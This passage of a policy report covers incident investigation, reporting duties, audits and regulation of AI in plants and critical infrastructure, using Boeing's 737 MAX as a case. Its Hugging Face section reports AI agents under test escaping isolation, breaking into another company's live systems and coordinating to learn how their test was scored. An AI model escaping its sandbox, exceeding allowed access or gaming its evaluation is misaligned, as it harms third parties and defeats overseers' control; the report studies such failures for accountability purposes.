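The model itself may also be unavailable to investigators. A vendor that learns of a fatal error has good reason to withdraw or correct the model that day, which may protect other plants but can destroy evidence. After a serious incident involving a high-risk system, the EU's AI Act requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes.

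Missing logs are mostly avoidable. The hypothetical column adviser in the safety case makes about 105,000 recommendations a year. If it reads 200 instruments each time, at eight bytes per reading, its inputs total about 170 megabytes a year, which costs almost nothing to store. Companies are more likely to lose the information that goes with the inputs, such as the model's version, the documents a language model consulted and whether the operator followed the advice. Amazon learned why the tool's advice was wrong by finding the outdated wiki page.

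The AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. Many investigations last longer than that, so someone has to order the company, soon after the accident, to preserve them. At an American chemical plant, investigators would also need to suspect early that a model was involved.

Some of the evidence may be in a vendor's data centre. The CSB has the power to demand it, but a company can cause long delays by objecting. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the rig's owner, Transocean, argued that the CSB had no authority to investigate. An appeals court ruled for the CSB more than four years after the blowout. Many hosted models would be retired within that time. A plant can avoid part of this problem if its original contract requires the vendor to keep every model version the plant uses and to give accident investigators access.

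### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first large test of how people investigate AI agents came from outside industry. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment that should have isolated them. Barkett and colleagues note that the agents escaped by using several security flaws in sequence and compromised live systems at another company, Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

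On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. METR, which called its work a brief independent investigation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

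This was fast and fairly open. The reports came out about six weeks after the attack, whereas the CSB expects to need 12 to 18 months for Longview. They also included a lot of detail that was embarrassing for OpenAI. It helped investigators that the agents had left messages in ordinary language, because a learned controller on a distillation column leaves only numbers.

But METR and Redwood had no legal right to any of the evidence. OpenAI held the agents' messages and reasoning, so they could examine only what the company agreed to provide. If they thought OpenAI was withholding a file, they could have complained publicly or refused to endorse the findings, but they couldn't have compelled the company to hand it over, as a CSB investigator can. There was also no public body to make recommendations and record whether OpenAI carried them out.

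Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened his own inquiry. Congress can compel evidence, though a senator has aims other than finding technical causes. OpenAI's cooperation with the two groups is encouraging, but nobody was hurt. If a company's model had contributed to 15 deaths, its lawyers would press it much harder to keep the records private.

### Who has to report

Several laws now require reports of serious AI incidents:

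| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, including those whose AI is a safety component in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | 15 days; ten after a death; two if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
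| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The dates in the first row are later than those in the original Act. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The duty to report has little practical effect until those rules apply.

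All four duties fit an industrial plant poorly. The EU's list of high-risk infrastructure includes electricity and gas supply but not refineries or chemical works. Some AI in these plants may count as high-risk under separate rules for products such as pressure equipment, but a controller used only to reduce steam consumption probably won't. The two state laws cover companies that develop frontier models, so they would not apply to a refinery that trained its own small controller.

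Even the Hugging Face incident may not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute at length whether this incident did.

An American plant must report an accidental chemical release to the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) within eight hours if the release kills or seriously injures someone or does at least $1 million of damage. The required details include the chemical, the casualties and any evacuation, but not the control software. The rule also does not cover a process disturbance that the automatic safety shutdown stops in time, so near misses involving a machine-learning controller can go unreported outside the company.

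### An accident board for AI

The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithm Safety Board in 2016, modelled partly on the NTSB. Barkett and colleagues, who object that AI companies largely police themselves, propose a similar independent investigator that would publish its findings in full, along with an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like aviation's.

One objection to a separate AI board is that existing boards already cover the accidents that matter most. The NTSB investigated Uber's crash in Tempe and found the software's faults as well as the company's. If a learned controller caused a refinery explosion, an AI board might study the model while the CSB studied the relief valves, and neither would be well placed to see how the two interacted. For industrial accidents, giving the CSB a few AI specialists and a secure budget would probably be better.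 A new board makes more sense for cases like Hugging Face, which belong to no established sector.

Investigators may also lack the expertise they need. Barkett and colleagues themselves point out that knowledge of frontier models accumulates in the companies that build them. The NTSB handles a similar problem by letting manufacturers help establish the facts, but aircraft designs change much more slowly than models do. Publishing the findings could also be risky, because a full account of how agents broke into a system might help someone else do it. Investigators can leave out the working exploit and still explain why the company didn't notice the break-in.

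Aviation's reporting system may be hard to copy for AI. Pilots report their mistakes partly because doing so can protect their licence. An engineer who notices an AI agent bypassing a restriction has no licence that a regulator could suspend, so the same immunity would be worth little to them. They are more likely to fear being fired, or to have signed a confidentiality agreement. A reporting system for AI would therefore need strong protection against dismissal and lawsuits.

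In 2022 the American government set up something close to an accident board for software, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought officials and industry experts together to study major security failures. The board could not compel evidence, but in 2024 it published a report that called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were studying a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. An AI board created by executive order could end just as abruptly, whereas Congress has kept the Chemical Safety Board open through six attempts to close it.

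### Do industries learn from disasters?

Industries improve after disasters much less consistently than the saying "safety rules are written in blood" suggests. Anderson, a specialist in human factors, points out in *Managing information* (2010) that London Underground had recorded about 800 fires before the King's Cross station fire killed 31 people in 1987. Debris from the fuel tank had struck the space shuttle on 79 of 113 missions before it caused the loss of Columbia in 2003. By then, NASA had already lost Challenger after accepting a different recurring fault.

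Similar accidents also recur at chemical plants. In 2021, workers removing the actuator from a valve at a LyondellBasell plant in La Porte, Texas, also removed parts that held in the pressure, and two of them died. Chemical Processing's *CSB Report on LyondellBasell Accident* says that workers had made this kind of mistake in at least four earlier incidents. In its 2026 report on an explosion that killed two people at a Givaudan plant, the CSB referred to two recommendations it had already made to the EPA and OSHA, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Publishes Givaudan Investigation Report* (2026).

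Slow regulators are part of the reason. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) wants more plants to have valves that staff can close from a safe distance, and it linked the lack of them to three disasters in 2019. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) reports that the CSB's recommendations to the EPA and OSHA on this were still open after more than two years. The CSB released a video on the subject in November 2026, but it can do little more by itself.

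These cases make failure to learn look more common than it is, because investigators visit the plants that didn't apply a lesson, not the ones that avoided an accident by replacing a dangerous valve after reading a report. Aviation provides good evidence of learning. Soon after the TWA crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and accidents of that type became much rarer.

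A change to equipment is probably easier to spread across an industry than a change in how companies are run. The FAA could specify a warning device and inspect for it. OSHA would find it harder to check whether a refinery had thought carefully before cutting staff. This may help explain why OSHA has not adopted the rule on such decisions that the CSB requested after Texas City.

An industry can learn from an accident and still draw too narrow a lesson. After 15 people died in and around trailers at Texas City, the American Petroleum Institute issued guidance on keeping portable buildings away from hazardous units. Twenty years later two people died at the Clairton coke works, and the Chemical Safety Board (2026) listed poor siting among the causes. The workshops at Longview stood around a tank of hot caustic liquid, but they were permanent buildings, which the guidance on portable ones did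 not cover. A company that reads about an AI accident elsewhere could make the same mistake if it bans the model involved but keeps staffing cuts that a different model had seemed to justify.

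## Who checks AI before it enters critical infrastructure?

It is better to find a dangerous fault before a system goes into service than to learn of it from an accident investigation. The people checking need enough information to recognise the fault and enough authority to stop the installation. In the well-documented case of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, many of the checkers worked for Boeing. The software involved was ordinary rule-based code, but a company could easily make the same mistakes with AI.

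### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which affected the plane's stability in some flight conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development* reports that MCAS at first relied on several sensors and could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees in ten seconds. The version that went into service could move it by 2.5 degrees in the same time and relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

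Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS in March 2016. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of the effects of part failures after that. The chief project engineer told the staff that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He also did not know that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

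In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered the 737 Max's MCAS software more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, another false reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. The aircraft had always carried two of these sensors, and Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that the FAA required MCAS to use data from both after the crashes.

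The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve designs on its behalf. It first kept the review of MCAS for itself but handed final approval to Boeing late in the process, according to Insurance Journal (2020). In 2015, one of the employees acting for the FAA asked whether a single failed sensor could affect MCAS. In 2016, one raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation, but colleagues discounted them and nobody told the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they felt undue pressure.

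Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS look unimportant. At a 2013 meeting, staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. Hours after the managers approved the stronger version, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

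The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, says that delegating some approvals, as most aviation authorities do, could be safe if the regulator stayed involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently, and Boeing had not kept the certification documents up to date as MCAS changed.

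The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations were still open in June 2026, including one to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft.

An independent checker might still have missed the problem if Boeing had shown them only the original design. The same could happen at a plant where an AI system first advises on one valve, later moves it directly and eventually controls 20 setpoints. Each step may look small, so the reviewer should compare the current system with the one in the original hazard study.

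### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on AI as a product, and its main safety duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, these systems are safety components used in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries and chemical works aren't on this list. AI used there can still be high-risk as a safety component of a product such as a pressure vessel, but only if EU law requires an outside body to check the product.

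Much depends on the meaning of "safety component". *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, an article by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that in the European Commission's view, a system can qualify if it is meant to prevent harm, or if it has another purpose but its failure may endanger people or property. A tool that plans maintenance could qualify on the second ground.

The Act's preamble seems narrower. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as a water-pressure monitor. A learned controller that runs a pumping station is arguably necessary, so its developer could claim that it falls outside the definition, even though its failure might do more damage than the monitor's.

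The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published for comment in May, would not settle such a dispute, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once.

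The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. For critical infrastructure, the Act lets the developer check its own compliance. No outside body has to approve the system before a grid operator installs it, although national authorities can investigate later. This is even weaker than the oversight of Boeing, where the FAA could decide an approval itself instead of delegating it to the company.

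The EU has postponed these duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to December 2027, Mondaq reports. Under the Act as first passed, a system already in service on the start date is exempt from most of the duties until somebody significantly changes its design. A private gas company that installs an AI system in 2027 could therefore run it for years without its developer having to meet most of them.

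### Standards for safety equipment

The electronic safety standard IEC 61508 is stricter about who does the checking. It requires an assessor who is independent of the designers, with greater independence for equipment that must be more reliable. At the lowest of its four reliability levels, another person may be enough, while the highest requires a separate organisation. Novel technology is also a reason to choose a more independent assessor.

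The 2010 edition contains little about AI. It recommends against using AI to correct faults at the three higher levels, and a company that does so anyway has to justify it. But these rules apply to safety functions such as an automatic trip. A learned controller usually belongs to the basic control system, so a company can install one without this kind of assessment if it claims no safety benefit from the controller.

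In January 2024 the standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It classifies AI systems partly by their role. A system may make decisions within a safety function, help engineers develop one, affect one indirectly, or be separate enough to have no effect on one. A steam-saving controller would count as an indirect influence if its mistakes made the trip activate more often.

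The report also sorts technologies into those that engineers can assess with existing methods, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate method is known. This helps with planning, but the report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements.

CISA notes in its joint guidance that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office computing. The three standards it recommends to plant owners all concern cybersecurity, which is a different problem from a controller that gets a temperature wrong.

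### Nuclear plants

The nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. It advises developers to consider how much autonomy the AI would have and how serious a failure would be, and to build on existing safety engineering. The paper sets out principles and adds no legal requirements. A study for the American regulator, published the following month, identified gaps in the regulator's existing guidance. For example, some of the guidance assumes that a person will carry out a task.

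Nuclear regulators approve far more in advance than most other safety regulators, but they don't check everything. An American plant can make many changes without asking the regulator first, as long as its own engineers find that each change meets a set of criteria. One is that the change must not increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally.

In late 2024 the owner of California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant announced that it would use a language-model tool to search the plant's documents. The tool doesn't control the reactor, but it could still rely on an outdated document, as Amazon's tool did.

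### Rules on the operator

Britain mostly regulates the company that runs a plant. The Health and Safety Executive has no separate rules for AI at major-hazard sites. It says existing law applies, and it expects companies to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety. The operator of a major-hazard site must take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident, whether or not the danger comes from AI. Chemical plants in the EU have a similar duty under Directive 2012/18/EU, even where the AI Act doesn't apply.

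The difference between regulating the product and regulating the operator is clearest for AI that only gives advice or plans work:

| Use of AI | Is it high-risk under the EU AI Act? | What a British inspector could ask |
|---|---|---|
| A learned controller saves steam at a chemical plant | Probably not | Can its worst output cause a release? |
| Software schedules tests of safety trips at a refinery | Probably not, because refineries aren't listed | Why is each test interval still safe? |
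| The same software schedules tests on a gas network | Possibly, if a missed test would endanger people | The same question |
| An engineer uses a general chatbot to draft an isolation procedure | Probably not at a chemical plant | Who checked the procedure against the equipment? |

The developer of scheduling software for a gas network could argue that it only prepares a decision for a person to make. The EU's AI Act exempts such preparatory tasks if they pose no significant risk. A chatbot used by an engineer is harder still to regulate as a product, because its developer may never have intended it for a gas network. A company that turns a chatbot into a safety component can take on the developer's duties under the Act, perhaps without realising it.

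A duty on the operator covers all four uses. It is the better way to regulate advisory tools because their safety depends on how the plant uses their answers. But inspectors can only ask about a tool if they know it exists. Buncefield operated under an earlier version of these duties, and inspectors did not prevent the explosion there.

Rules on the product have the advantage of applying to the developer, who knows what data the model was trained on and when the model changed. A company that runs a plant can ask for this information, but a small company may lack the bargaining power to get it from a large vendor.

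The joint guidance that CISA led recommends keeping an inventory of AI components and anything that relies on them, which could help inspectors find these tools. Britain could require the operator of a major-hazard site to include this inventory in the safety report it already gives the regulator. The inventory should also cover AI that schedules tests or drafts procedures, since a list of plant equipment could easily omit a chatbot on an engineer's laptop.

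CISA's other recommendations are mostly sensible engineering. It advises companies to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, then to test the AI away from the live plant. Recommendations from advisory systems should go through management of change, and if AI is rewriting control logic, the company should add points where a person can intervene. Operators should learn to check the AI against other instruments and their own senses. The company should also decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before the plant returns to conventional control.

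The guidance recommends that contracts with vendors explain the AI features in detail and state whether the vendor may train its models on the plant's data. It also advises owners to ask whether the product can work without a permanent connection to the vendor. Following this advice will probably make a company safer, but it is voluntary.

### Third-party audits

Plants that use large general-purpose models rely on developers whose internal practices they can't inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors inspect those practices on everyone's behalf. The auditors would have access to staff and to confidential information, including training processes and records of decisions, and would publish their conclusions without revealing trade secrets.

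Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which is the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

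Their most useful proposal for plants is that audit findings should expire. A finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the model changes, so auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and it would lapse when those conditions were no longer met. If the auditors shared these conditions with a refinery, it would have a reason to repeat its own tests after an update that the vendor considered trivial.

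Neither an audit nor a developer's own safety case would show that the model is safe at a particular refinery, so the plant would still need someone to check how it uses the model.

The auditors also need to be independent in practice. Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they want alternatives to having the audited company pay. Barkett and colleagues go further and want evaluators to have funding that doesn't come from the developer and access that doesn't depend on its cooperation. The 737 MAX seems to justify the stricter version, since an auditor who needs next year's contract may feel much the same pressure as a Boeing employee. That version would need public money or a levy, and a law to compel access.

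Barkett and colleagues would also require companies to answer safety objections in writing and refer the objections to people outside the management chain under pressure to deliver. This costs less than an audit, and a chemical plant could adopt it immediately. At Boeing, concerns about MCAS might then have reached people other than the colleagues who dismissed them.

### The cost of checking

Critics say new duties produce paperwork and delay tools that would prevent accidents. The 737 MAX case gives the first complaint some support, because the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's documentation was so extensive and fragmented that it was hard to tell whether MCAS complied with the rules. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules would be enough on their own.

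Strict rules can also encourage companies to describe new technology as something familiar, as Boeing did. Under the AI Act, a vendor has a similar reason to call its product an optimiser instead of a safety component. A duty based on what the system can do to the plant would be harder to avoid by relabelling the product.

Whether delaying an AI tool causes or prevents accidents on average depends on how likely the tool is to have a serious hidden fault. Suppose 200 plants each average one major accident every 10,000 years, and the tool would halve that rate. Delaying it for two years would result in an average of 0.02 extra accidents (200 × 2 × 0.00005). If the tool instead disabled part of the plants' protection and made accidents 15 times as frequent, as in the earlier example, two years of use would result in an average of 0.56 extra accidents.

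On these invented figures, a check that always found the fault would be worth the delay if more than about one tool in 30 had it. If the check found only half the faulty tools, more than about one in 15 would have to be faulty. A quick review makes more sense for a model that can only flag a suspect gauge, because little harm is likely if operators keep watching the gauge themselves. A long, independent review is much easier to justify when the AI shares a sensor with the trip or decides how often to test it.
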